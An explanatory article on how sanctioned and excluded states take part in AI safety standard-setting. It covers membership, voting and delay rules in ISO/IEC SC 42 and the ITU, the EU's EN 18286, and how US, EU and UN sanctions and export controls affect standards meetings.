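# Participation of excluded and sanctioned states in AI safety standard-setting

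## What an AI safety standard is, and what it means to be excluded or sanctioned

A standard is a published technical document that sets requirements, methods or definitions, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. AI safety standards cover how companies manage the risks of their AI systems, how engineers test those systems, and what terms like "robustness" mean. Several international bodies write them, and a country with a vote in one may have no seat in another.

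Russia, for example, votes on AI standards through its national standards body, GOST R, in SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). When SC 42's parent committee met in São Paulo in May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed the Russian Federation among its P-members, the national bodies that take part and must vote, alongside the United States and the United Kingdom. But neither Russia nor China is a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network), where government institutes work out how to test advanced AI. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan,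 Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

People disagree about which arrangement produces better standards, and their arguments are hard to follow without knowing what the standards do and what "excluded" means in each case.

### The bodies, and how a voluntary document gains force

ISO was founded in 1947 and writes standards on nearly everything, from screw threads to quality management. IEC does the same for electrical and electronic technology. The members of both are national bodies, one for each country, such as ANSI, a private non-profit, for the United States. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states, so governments represent their countries directly. Each of the three organizations has its own rules on admission and voting.

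SC 42's parent committee created it at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, and it first met in Beijing the following April. An American chairs it and ANSI runs its secretariat. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 75 national bodies belonged to the committee in September 2025, 49 as participating members (P-members) and 26 as observers (O-members). About a third of the 75 were from developing countries. ISO lists the ITU, the OECD and the World Trade Organization among SC 42's liaison organizations, which can contribute to the work but have no vote.

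None of this makes a standard binding. Law is the strongest way to do that, and the EU's AI Act is the clearest current case. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, with written procedures for tasks such as risk management, validation and record-keeping. It doesn't describe that system in detail, so the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to do so. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced the resulting standard, EN 18286, the first published in support of the Act (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

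EN 18286 became applicable on 14 October 2026 through a Commission decision in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers that follow the standard now get what BSI, the British standards body, describes as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming they meet the duties it covers. Providers may choose not to follow it, but they must then show compliance on their own. The EU's AI Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

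Russia, China and the United States have no vote in CEN or CENELEC, so one of the AI standards with the most legal weight comes from a much narrower group than SC 42. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) explains that companies already using the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing system onto the Act's duties.

Contracts can also make a standard binding. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can require the supplier to follow a given standard even if the law does not.

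Buyers usually also want proof that a product or organization meets a standard. Conformity assessment provides it through testing, auditing and certification. For AI, an independent certifier audits a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate. The certifier must meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, on the competence and rigor of such audits. Accreditation bodies then check the certifiers, and a certificate is about as reliable as the weakest of these checks.

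### Four kinds of AI safety standard

Few of these documents have "safety" in the title, so it makes more sense to define an AI safety standard by its function, as a standard that helps people prevent, find or measure harm from AI systems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped the word from its own name in December 2025. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

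Management system standards apply to organizations. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. A company that followed these procedures but used bad judgment could hold a valid certificate and still release a dangerous model.

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on how to identify, weigh and treat the risks of AI. It contains no requirements, so auditors cannot certify against it.

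Some standards describe how to test AI systems themselves. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing how robust a neural network is. Roughly, an engineer picks a range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photo by less than some small amount, and tries to prove mathematically that the network's answer stays the same across that range. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a thousand passed tests, but it is very hard to produce for large models. SC 42 is writing a broader series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Its business plan lists the part on machine learning systems that continue to learn as more than five years away.

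Evaluation practices agreed between governments are the newest kind of standard. The International Network completed its first best practice document in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators and covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, and draw out a model's full capabilities (capability elicitation). It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Network's document fits the definition of a standard because it is published, sets out methods, and binds nobody. Its ten members agreed it among themselves, whereas SC 42 would have put a draft to a vote of national bodies.

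### Four ways of being outside

People use "excluded" and "sanctioned" loosely, and end up treating quite different situations as one.

A place may be ineligible for membership in a standards body. Taiwan has no seat in ISO or the ITU, where the People's Republic of China holds the Chinese seat. Taiwan is not under broad sanctions, and its factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

A state under sanctions may still be a member of a standards body. Russia keeps its membership and vote in ISO and IEC while US and EU measures restrict its trade and payments. In an undated list, the Russian Standardization Institute, a federal body, says Russia runs the secretariats of three committees, including IEC's committee on terminology. Sanctions can leave a member's right to vote intact but make it harder to pay fees or attend meetings.

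A state may be excluded because it has not been invited. A small group of governments founded the International Network, and other states remain outside until the members invite them. This is not necessarily a punishment. After a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members chose to meet next at the India AI Impact Summit, although India is not a member.

Finally, a state may be a full member while some of its companies are on a restriction list. China is in this position in ISO, IEC and the ITU. The US Entity List names foreign organizations to which suppliers may not send controlled goods and technology without a licence. The US government added the telecoms company Huawei to it in 2019. But China is not under broad economic sanctions from the UN, the United States or the EU, and its national body leads SC 42's working group on computational approaches.

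One country can be in more than one of these situations, depending on the body.

| Place | Seat in ISO and the ITU | Seat in the International Network | Under broad economic sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Belarus | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iran | Yes | No | Yes |
| North Korea | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cuba | Yes | No | Yes (US embargo) |
| Taiwan | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |

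An excluded state is one that is ineligible for, suspended from or not invited to a particular body. A sanctioned state is one under broad economic sanctions. North Korea is sanctioned but is still a member of ISO, while Taiwan is excluded but not sanctioned.

### The two rival claims

The case for broad membership is that AI systems cross borders, so a standard written only by the United States and its partners leaves out places where people build and use a great deal of AI. States that had a vote are more likely to regard the result as fair and to adopt it. More countries also means more reviewers, some of whom will know about languages and uses that the others miss. The International Network's members accept part of this argument. Their points of agreement, set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, include testing across languages and cultures, because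 safeguards may work differently from place to place.

Governments with a stake in the matter also make the case. Anton Shalaev, the head of GOST R, has said that international standardization acts independently of politics, according to the Russian Standardization Institute. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), the agreement commits WAICO to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". Russia gains if people see ISO as above politics, and China gains from hosting WAICO. Their interests are no reason to think the argument is wrong, but they mean that the two countries' endorsement adds little to it.

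The argument for narrower membership is that rivals on the same committee may vote against each other's drafts whatever the merits, or water down a text until nobody objects to it. A government that uses AI for repression could also use its seat to soften a requirement, or cite the seat as a sign of approval. If this happens often enough, the companies with the most expertise take their work elsewhere, and the broader body produces weak standards.

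A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains information that could itself help, and the test loses its value if its questions leak into training data. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency in evaluation but would still withhold sensitive datasets like these. Ten institutes that trust each other can probably share such material more safely than 75 national bodies can.

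Speed is also often given as a reason for narrow membership, but the record supports this less than one might expect. SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024), and the standard came out a little over three years later. The International Network published its first best practice document 20 months after its founding, but that document is guidance, not a set of requirements for auditors. EN 18286 is a closer comparison because it sets requirements for a management system. The Commission made its request in May 2023 and the standard came out in July 2026, so CEN and CENELEC took about as long as SC 42, even though they had no Russian or Chinese delegates. The participation of rival states is probably not the main reason that standards take years.

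Supporters and opponents of including excluded states could both be right, but about different documents. A management system standard contains nothing dangerous to share, and it becomes more useful as more countries accept the certificate. A test for weapons knowledge is dangerous to share and becomes less useful as more countries see it. The harder disagreement is over how a state responds to being excluded. It might adopt the standard anyway, ignore it, or join others in writing a competing one.

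### What would count as evidence

Both claims are about legitimacy, uptake and technical quality, and all three words are vague enough to let either side declare victory.

Legitimacy means having a right to set rules, or being believed to have it. One can judge the right by procedure, including who had a vote, whether outsiders could read and comment on drafts, and whether objections got an answer. Judging the belief requires looking at how the affected parties behave, above all those who lost the vote or never had one. A suitable list of countries isn't enough to establish either. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the way European bodies write AI standards. She asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards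 for AI* (2026).

Uptake means adoption in national catalogues, law, contracts or practice, and a standard can be adopted in one of these without the others. Russia, a sanctioned state, has adopted ISO/IEC 42005, SC 42's international guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems, as GOST R 72514-2026, in force since 1 May 2026. The Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published* (2026) describes how the institute worked from its own Russian translation. Adoption in the national catalogue does not establish whether any Russian developer carries out impact assessments as a result, which is what matters for safety.

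A standard's technical quality is how well it does its job. Two readers should understand a definition the same way, two laboratories should get the same result from a test method, and companies that meet a requirement should cause less harm than those that don't. The reduction in harm is by far the hardest of these to measure. Easier signs of quality include the errors that reviewers catch in a draft and the corrections made after publication. The number of reviewers is easy to count but is not itself a sign of quality.

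Politicization means deciding a technical matter on foreign policy grounds instead of technical merit. Having national interests does not by itself count. NIST (2026) said that CAISI, its AI center and the US member of the International Network, would "advocate for U.S. interests" there, along with rigorous measurement science, and other members probably do the same for their own countries. Suspending or excluding a state is a political decision about membership, and it counts as politicization in this sense only when it affects what the standards contain or who does the technical work.

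Evidence for it would be a stated reason, or votes that follow alliances when the technical comments do not. This test is hard to meet, as one small ballot shows. ISO/TC 154 (2026), the ISO committee on data and documents in commerce and administration, voted on its representatives to SC 42, with candidates from the Russian and South Korean national bodies. Seven members approved, twelve abstained and none voted against. The abstentions might be a protest against the Russian candidate, or they might come from national bodies with no opinion about who acts as liaison between the two committees. The same ballot covered the Korean candidate, so the tally can't separate the two explanations. Far fewer abstentions in a run of similar ballots without a Russian candidate would separate them.

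## Rules of admission, expulsion and voting in ISO, IEC and the ITU

The ISO/TC 154 ballot passed with seven votes in favour and twelve abstentions, because abstentions do not count in ISO and IEC committee votes. Such rules decide what a sanctioned state can do with its seat and how hard it is for other states to take the seat away. ISO and IEC now share one rulebook for writing standards. The ITU's is very different and gives a single objecting state far more power.

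### Getting in

To join ISO, a national standards body must show that it is the body most representative of standardization in its country. Since 1 October 2012, the country must also be "officially recognized by the United Nations", in the wording of the 2026 Statutes of ISO. The phrase is imprecise, because the UN admits states as members and does not, strictly speaking, recognize them, but the condition still excludes Taiwan. Sanctions do not affect whether a country meets it. Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Cuba all qualify because they are UN members.

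ISO's governing board, the Council, decides whether to admit full members, called member bodies. Twenty-one member bodies have a vote on the Council. Under the Rules of Procedure in force in August 2021 (ISO, 2021), an applicant that the Council rejects can appeal to the whole membership. Countries without a member body can become correspondent or subscriber members. These members have no vote, and the Secretary-General can approve them without the Council, according to ISO's membership guide.

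IEC has its own statutes and members, called National Committees, and ISO's decisions about membership do not bind it. SC 42, the AI subcommittee, belongs to both organizations. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) gives each country one vote in a joint committee. If a country's ISO member and its IEC committee both want to take part, they must send a single delegation, with one of them responsible for it. So a country could probably keep its seat in SC 42 through either organization, and expelling it from ISO alone might not remove it.

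Any UN member can join the ITU without a vote by acceding to its founding treaties, the Constitution and the Convention. A state outside the UN needs the approval of two-thirds of the ITU's members. Even a UN member under very heavy sanctions therefore has a right to join the ITU, but its standards body would still need the ISO Council's approval to join ISO.

### Being removed

Under ISO's 2021 rules, a member body that has not paid its dues by 31 December loses its rights from 1 January until it pays the arrears. It can't vote or sit on any ISO organ, which under the Statutes includes technical committees. After three unpaid years in a row, ISO treats the body as having left, and the Council decides whether to readmit it.

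If banks refused to transfer a sanctioned state's dues from 2026 onward, its standards body would lose its vote on 1 January 2027 and its membership around the end of 2028, without any vote to expel it. The dues clause has no exception for members that are willing but unable to pay.

The Council can also exclude a member "for cause", a phrase the Statutes' article on membership does not define. Members who wanted to expel a state for invading its neighbor could argue that war defeats the object of ISO, which includes easing international trade and developing cooperation. The state's defenders could reply that "cause" should mean breaking ISO's own rules, for instance by copying and selling its standards. This narrower reading seems safer, since the broader one would give the Council a reason to expel almost any member at war. But the text doesn't settle the matter, and the Council both decides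 on exclusions and makes the final decision on unresolved appeals.

The ISO Council might not need many votes to exclude a member. Under the 2021 rules, ten voting members were a quorum at a Council meeting, and a majority of the members represented there decided. If exclusion follows this ordinary rule, it would take eleven votes with all 21 members present and six at a meeting of ten. In 2021 the six largest contributors to ISO's work held automatic seats, and the whole membership elected the others.

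The Statutes also let the Council suspend "certain rights" of a member if the best interest of the organization requires it. This test is vaguer than cause, and it would allow measures short of expulsion, such as taking away a member's vote but not its access to documents. Neither power extends to IEC, whose governing bodies would have to act under its own statutes.

SC 42 could not vote Russia off the committee even if every other member wanted to. Under the Directives, all national bodies in good standing have the right to take part in any committee, and each chooses whether to be a P-member or an O-member. A P-member can lose that status only by failing to take part. If it misses a required ballot, or if it skips two committee meetings in a row and has no experts on the technical work, it gets a reminder. If it doesn't reply satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an O-member. After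 12 months it can ask to be a P-member again, and ISO and IEC have to grant the request. Remote attendance counts, so a national body whose delegates can't get visas can remain a P-member.

Expelling a state from the ITU is much harder, because the ITU Constitution contains no procedure for it. A state can leave by denouncing the treaty, but only the state itself can do this. A state that owes at least two years of contributions loses its vote until it pays, but remains a member.

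ITU members would have to amend the Constitution to create a power of expulsion. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the delegations with voting rights at a plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest body, which normally meets every four years. It would bind only the states that ratified it, and a state facing expulsion would presumably not ratify it. A conference can bar a government's delegates from meetings, as happened to South Africa under apartheid, but the state remains a party to the treaty.

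### From proposal to published standard

The current edition of the Directives replaced separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. ISO (2026) told its members in a May letter that the edition would take effect on 5 October 2026. Older descriptions of the procedure may therefore be out of date, though the main thresholds are unchanged.

Any national body can propose a project. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve it, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those in favor must also promise experts to work on it. A vote against counts only if it comes with a written justification, but the committee's secretariat isn't allowed to judge the justification's merits. A country could probably cite foreign policy as its reason and still have its vote counted.

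A working group of experts writes the draft and sends it to the committee for comments, usually for eight weeks. The committee normally doesn't vote at this stage. Its chair decides whether there is consensus, meaning that no important group still opposes the draft on a substantial issue, even if support isn't unanimous. The chair has to hear a member that keeps objecting and try in good faith to resolve the problem, but under the Directives, sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If consensus is in doubt, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough for the draft to advance.

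The main vote comes at the enquiry stage. Every national body in ISO and IEC can vote on the draft for 12 weeks, even if it has never taken any interest in the committee. The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favor.
- No more than one-quarter of all the votes cast, by P-members and everyone else, are against.

A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it usually holds a final six-week vote with the same two conditions.

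The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments. If the comments aren't clearly technical, the committee's manager must contact the national body within two weeks, and if they can't agree, the question goes to the board that oversees technical work. A protest vote with an openly political explanation therefore shouldn't count at this stage. But a state that wants to vote no for other reasons can easily get around the rule by citing a real technical flaw, since nearly every draft has one.

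### What a handful of states could block

If only P-members vote, the one-quarter condition is always the harder one to meet, and a draft needs at least three votes in favor for each vote against. SC 42 had 49 P-members in September 2025. If all of them vote yes or no, a quarter of the votes is 12.25, so 12 votes against would not block the draft but 13 would. If only 30 vote yes or no, a quarter is 7.5, so 8 votes against would block it.

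The number of votes cast can easily fall that low. P-members have to vote, but an abstention satisfies the obligation, and the Directives encourage a national body to abstain if it has no expert input or no national agreement. Each abstention from a member that would otherwise have voted yes makes it slightly easier for opponents to block a draft.

If a draft fails, the committee can still publish it in a weaker form, as a Technical Specification. This may also contain requirements, but it needs only two-thirds of the P-members voting and has no one-quarter condition. Publicly Available Specifications, which committees use for urgent needs, and Technical Reports, which only give information, need a simple majority. The table shows how many votes against would stop each kind of document if no one outside the committee votes.

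| P-members voting yes or no | International Standard | Technical Specification | Publicly Available Specification or Technical Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 13 | 17 | 25 |
| 30 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 19 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The five states under broad sanctions are Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Even if all five were P-members of SC 42 and always voted together, they would need eight allies to block an International Standard when all 49 members voted. They could block it alone only if at least 30 members abstained, leaving no more than 14 yes votes. Russia voting no by itself could not block a standard with three or more yes votes.

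Blocking a standard is still possible. Thirteen members are about a quarter of the committee, and China, Russia and states that share some of their views on AI could in principle reach that number. The United States and its allies could probably do so more easily. But if 13 to 16 members voted against, the majority could still publish a Technical Specification.

The explanations also matter in a close vote. Suppose 36 members vote for a draft and 13 against, and two of the 13 give only political reasons. If those two votes are not counted, the tally is 36 to 11 and the draft passes.

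Votes from national bodies outside SC 42 can help either side. If 20 of them join the 49 P-members and all 20 vote yes, opponents on the committee need 17 votes instead of 13 to block a draft. Outside bodies can also block a draft themselves. If all 49 P-members supported it, 17 outside votes against would be enough, and if five P-members opposed it, ten would be enough. Such a campaign would take a lot of diplomacy over a technical document, and each outside body would have to send technical comments with its vote.

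### How the ITU approves a text

ITU study groups write the organization's standards, which it calls Recommendations. Companies can take part in these groups as Sector Members, but states make the final decision whenever there is serious disagreement. The subject of a Recommendation determines which of two approval procedures applies.

Texts with policy or regulatory implications go through the traditional procedure, set out in Resolution 1 of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, the ITU's main meeting on standards. After the study group decides that a draft is mature, the ITU consults the member states for at least three months. The draft goes forward only if at least 70% of the states that reply support considering it for approval. The study group then decides at a meeting. Approval must be unopposed, so a single state present can block the text by maintaining its objection.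 A state that dislikes the draft but doesn't want to block it can abstain.

More technical texts go through the alternative procedure in Recommendation A.8. Once the study group agrees that a draft is ready, states and Sector Members have four weeks to comment. If nobody makes a substantive comment, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. Otherwise the group tries to resolve the comments. If disagreement lasts until a study group meeting, the text can still pass unless two or more of the member states present oppose it. A draft that turns out to have policy implications moves to the traditional procedure, where a single member state can block it.

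Russia and Iran could therefore stop an ITU text even though their votes on the same subject in SC 42 would have almost no effect. This is a particular problem for AI safety. A Recommendation on how to report the error rate of a speech recognizer would probably go through the alternative procedure. One on when regulators should be able to inspect a model has obvious regulatory implications, so Russia, Iran or the United States could block it alone. Supporters could take a deadlocked text to the Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, but the Assembly normally meets every four years and works by consensus whenever it can.

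The ITU's rule protects a state in the minority from texts it can't accept, which the rules of ISO and IEC do not. Its drawback is that the text has to be acceptable to the least willing state present.

### Influence that needs no vote

Most of the wording of an ISO or IEC draft is written before national bodies vote on it. The body that proposes a project should, if possible, supply a first draft, and it nominates the project leader, who manages the work until publication. The committee can appoint a project editor to update the text. The leader and editor must both set aside their national positions, and the editor must follow the working group's instructions.

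That still leaves them some influence. In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An auditor can fail a developer for not testing its system before release if the standard says the developer "shall" do so, but not if it says "should". A reviewer with eight weeks to read a 60-page draft may not notice the difference, though whoever wrote the sentence knew about it from the start. An editor who wanted to weaken a requirement would have to get the change past the other experts in the group, so this is more likely to work on clauses that attract little attention than on well-known ones.

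Only P-members and certain partner organizations can appoint experts to the working groups, where the drafting happens. O-members can comment on drafts and attend committee meetings but can't take part in the drafting, so a state that drops from P-member to O-member probably loses more than its one vote in 49. The experts take part in a personal capacity and don't have to defend their country's position, though the Directives recommend that they keep in close contact with the national body that appointed them.

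People from places with no seat can take part through partner organizations. A non-profit international association can apply for category A liaison in ISO and IEC, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting. It can then propose new projects and appoint experts, who can lead projects, but it has no vote. The liaison rules set no condition on the experts' nationality, so an engineer from Taiwan could help write an AI standard on behalf of an association, although Taiwan's own standards body could not send anyone.

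Commenting is the form of influence that takes the least effort. The committee has to respond to every comment it receives, including those from O-members and partner organizations, and a good comment can change the text whoever sends it. A national body that sends 200 comments can also slow the work down, even if none are accepted, because the working group has to answer each one.

Two P-members can slow a draft further. If they disagree within eight weeks with the secretariat's proposal to move on after comments, there has to be a meeting about the draft. An in-person committee meeting needs at least 16 weeks' notice. If the meeting doesn't produce agreement, a new draft follows within 12 weeks, and members get at least another eight weeks to comment. These steps add up to 44 weeks, or about ten months. A virtual meeting would cut eight weeks from this, and a sensible chair could save more.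 Two P-members can also force a meeting after the enquiry vote if they disagree with the chair's decision on how to proceed.

Under the new Directives, a project ends automatically if it has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months or the final approval stage within 36. The committee can get one extension of up to a year. ISO described this to its members as a single, stricter timeline for all projects. The deadline was meant to impose discipline, but it also makes delay a more useful tactic. The best defenses are probably to start with a nearly finished draft and to ask for the extension early. The chair can also overrule objectors once the committee has heard them.

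A single member can cause smaller delays. Committees often settle routine questions by circulating them for four weeks and treating silence as agreement, but one objection from a P-member forces a vote. A committee can act on late meeting documents only if all P-members present agree. These rules give small delegations the time they need to consult at home, but a member can also use them in bad faith.

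Appeals are slower and less useful for stopping a text. A P-member of SC 42 has eight weeks to appeal a decision to JTC 1, and the appeal can then go to the technical management board and finally to the council board. An appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or concern content that might damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote, so an appeal can delay little besides publication.

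Under the Directives, a state can also vote on a standard it had no part in writing. An outside organization can apply to become a Recognized Submitter, and if two-thirds of the P-members voting agree, it can offer SC 42 a finished document for adoption as an International Standard. After another two-thirds vote to start the process, the document goes to the usual enquiry ballot. If it passes, the committee normally publishes it unchanged and saves the technical comments for a later revision. If the comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption stops or the document goes through the ordinary procedure. A small group of like-minded countries could therefore write a standard through their own organization and submit it to a vote that includes Russia and China. Those two could try to assemble a blocking quarter, but their experts would have had no part in the drafting.

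Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a state was using any of these methods in bad faith. Participants may not comment publicly on what others said or proposed in meetings, and journalists can't attend. The report on an enquiry vote, with the comments and the secretariat's answers, goes to the national bodies. If a member sent 200 trivial comments to use up the time allowed, almost nobody except its colleagues on the committee would see this.

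## What sanctions and export controls stop, and what they allow

ISO and IEC rules give Russia a vote in SC 42, but the other participants have to obey the laws of their own countries. If an engineer from GOST R, an American from a software company and a German from a university sit in the same working group, sanctions law mostly affects what the American and the German may do while the Russian is there.

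Two kinds of US law matter for American participants. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions, which restrict dealings with particular countries, organizations and people. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, which restrict transfers of technology. Explaining a controlled design to a foreigner counts as an export under US law even if nothing crosses a border, so a committee meeting can raise the same legal questions as a shipment of chips.

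### Sitting in the same meeting

The problem first came up in 2011, when experts on ISO's oil and gas committees worried, according to ISO, that writing standards with people from embargoed countries might break US sanctions. Export Law Blog's *OFAC Says Participation in ISO with Iran Doesn't Violate U.S. Sanctions* recounts that Iran was a particular concern and that ANSI asked OFAC for guidance.

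OFAC replied in August 2012 that the work did not violate its sanctions. According to ANSI's *Federal Government Activities*, OFAC gave two grounds. The first was an exemption for "informational materials", which exists because Congress barred presidents from using emergency sanctions powers to restrict trade in things like books and films. The second was a general licence, a standing permission that anyone may use without applying, which covers collaboration on written publications. OFAC can revoke a licence but not the exemption, which comes from Congress.

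OFAC has traditionally read the exemption as covering only finished works, which leaves out draft standards. The licence does cover drafts, and OFAC had already pointed to a licence for standards development in *Case No. IA 6489*, its reply to IEEE, a US engineering association that writes its own standards. But the licence in the Iran regulations excludes dealings with the Iranian government, which includes Iran's national standards body.

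After OFAC answered ANSI in 2012, the American Petroleum Institute asked for clarification. OFAC's 2014 reply seemed to weaken what it had told ANSI, according to an editor's note to OFAC's *Case No. CU-2015-318654-1*. ANSI wrote again in January 2015, and OFAC answered separately for Iran, Sudan, North Korea and Cuba between 2016 and 2018.

OFAC's reply on Iran put standards work under the exemption, which is the firmer legal basis. ANSI's *OFAC issues further confirmation of its 2012 guidance on US participation* (2016) reports that OFAC recognized that national bodies in embargoed countries already contribute to ISO and IEC standards and adopt them at home. This is more a description of how the system works than an argument that a draft counts as a finished publication, but it would reassure Americans working alongside Iranian delegates.

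ANSI took a similar position on Russia in March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. It advised that Americans could keep working on international standards with Russian participants if the process stayed open and nobody shared proprietary or controlled information. ISO's Secretary-General, Sergio Mujica (2022), passed this on to all ISO members. He presented it as ANSI's advice, so it carries less weight than a letter from OFAC.

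The American may attend, comment on a draft and argue with the Russian delegate about its wording, but may not hand over the company's unpublished test results or a controlled chip design. The advice also doesn't cover side business, such as a consulting contract with the Russian delegate's employer.

The German's position has a vaguer basis. According to Mujica, European Commission officials had "informally indicated" that ISO meetings could count as multilateral or regional meetings, which EU participants may attend even when Russians are present. The German standards body DIN (2022) had reported the same initial feedback four days earlier and applied it to meetings with Belarusians too. Both relayed what officials had told them in the fourth week of the war, and the EU has added many sanctions since.

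DIN also said it couldn't give a legal assessment. ISO considers the work lawful but tells anyone with concerns to make their own assessment. A cautious university lawyer would therefore find no organization willing to take responsibility for attendance, although several think it is legal.

### What the UN measures add

US and EU sanctions mainly bind Americans and Europeans, but UN Security Council sanctions bind every UN member state, so they could in principle affect every participant in a standards meeting.

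The Council's strictest rule on scientific work concerns North Korea. Resolution 2321, of November 2016, requires states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people who officially represent North Korea or whom it sponsors, apart from medical exchanges. Cooperation in nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing methods can go ahead only if the Council's sanctions committee approves each activity. In any other field, the state that wants to cooperate can decide for itself that the activity won't help North Korea's weapons programs, but it must notify the committee in advance.

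The resolution could plausibly apply to SC 42, because a delegate from the North Korean standards body represents North Korea. But it doesn't mention standards bodies, and people could reasonably disagree about whether sitting on a standards committee with dozens of other countries counts as cooperation with one of them. Most AI standards would fall under the looser exception, but a standard on AI in factories might come under advanced manufacturing and need the sanctions committee's approval. A cautious government would notify the sanctions committee before its experts joined a working group with a North Korean in it, though joining a different group would probably be easier.

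The measures on Iran are much narrower. In September 2025 the UN restored six resolutions from 2006 to 2010, after France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure for doing so. These resolutions forbid technical assistance with uranium enrichment and ballistic missiles, freeze the assets of named people and organizations, and restrict travel by some of those people. They also call on states to prevent specialized training that would help Iran's nuclear or missile work. None of the resolutions suspends scientific cooperation in general.

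An Iranian expert on AI risk management can attend SC 42 under UN rules much as before, unless the expert or their employer is on the UN sanctions list. Russia and China reject the restored UN sanctions as invalid, so their delegates presumably don't face even this limit. The EU has also restored its own sanctions on Iran, which go further than the UN's on trade and banking.

### Getting there and paying the dues

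Experts who have the right to attend a meeting still need to enter the host country, and ISO and IEC have no power over visas. In June 2025 the United States suspended entry for Iranian nationals, with a few exceptions. In November 2025 the European Commission stopped most Russians from getting multiple-entry visas, so a Russian expert who follows a committee around Europe has to apply again for each trip. Neither measure is about standards, but both make attendance harder than the guidance on standards suggests.

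Sanctions also limit what Americans can do when they travel to Iran. In *Case No. IA 2012 295460 1*, guidance to a US railway engineering association, OFAC suggested that Americans are not allowed to give presentations at conferences inside Iran. They may present to Iranians in the United States or a third country, within the terms of a general licence. The association asked only about conferences, so the letter doesn't settle what an American could do at an ISO committee meeting in Tehran. Lawyers would probably advise joining by video or asking for another host.

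Delegates who can't travel can still attend by video, but they miss the dinners and corridor conversations where people often work out compromises. A Russian delegate who always attends by video is probably less persuasive than one in the room.

Membership dues are a less obvious obstacle. Paying them to a Swiss organization isn't a crime, but the money has to go through banks. In March 2022 the EU cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. Dollar payments usually pass through a US bank, which can't process most transfers from Iran. Even when a payment is legal, a bank may refuse it because checking it costs more than the fee is worth.

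Iran lost its vote in the UN General Assembly in January 2022 over unpaid dues, which it blamed on US sanctions. It got the vote back after South Korea paid about $18 million from Iranian money frozen there, with the US Treasury's agreement. Russia could lose its vote at ISO in the same way, under the rule on arrears, but it was still a P-member of SC 42's parent committee in May 2026, so its payments are probably getting through.

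### Huawei and the Entity List

The US Entity List, which includes many Chinese technology companies, has probably caused more trouble for standards work than any embargo on a whole country. It restricted the technology Americans could share with Huawei at standards meetings, but never barred Huawei from attending.

The US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List on 16 May 2019. Anyone exporting items subject to US export rules, including technical information, to Huawei or its listed affiliates then needed a licence. Huawei was a major contributor to 5G standards, so US engineers risked breaking the law by discussing a proposal with Huawei's engineers. Six days later the department issued a temporary licence that allowed, among other things, the exchanges needed to develop 5G standards. It extended this licence until 13 August 2020.

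Three longer-lasting rules followed, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) describes in the most recent of them.

| Measure | Listed parties covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary licence, May 2019 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | It expired in August 2020 |
| Rule of June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | It did not cover other listed companies |
| Rule of September 2022 | Companies listed under the Entity List's main provision | It left out over 400 entities listed under other provisions |
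| Rule of July 2024 | Everyone covered by the Bureau's end-user controls | It does not cover sensitive technology or unpublished standards |

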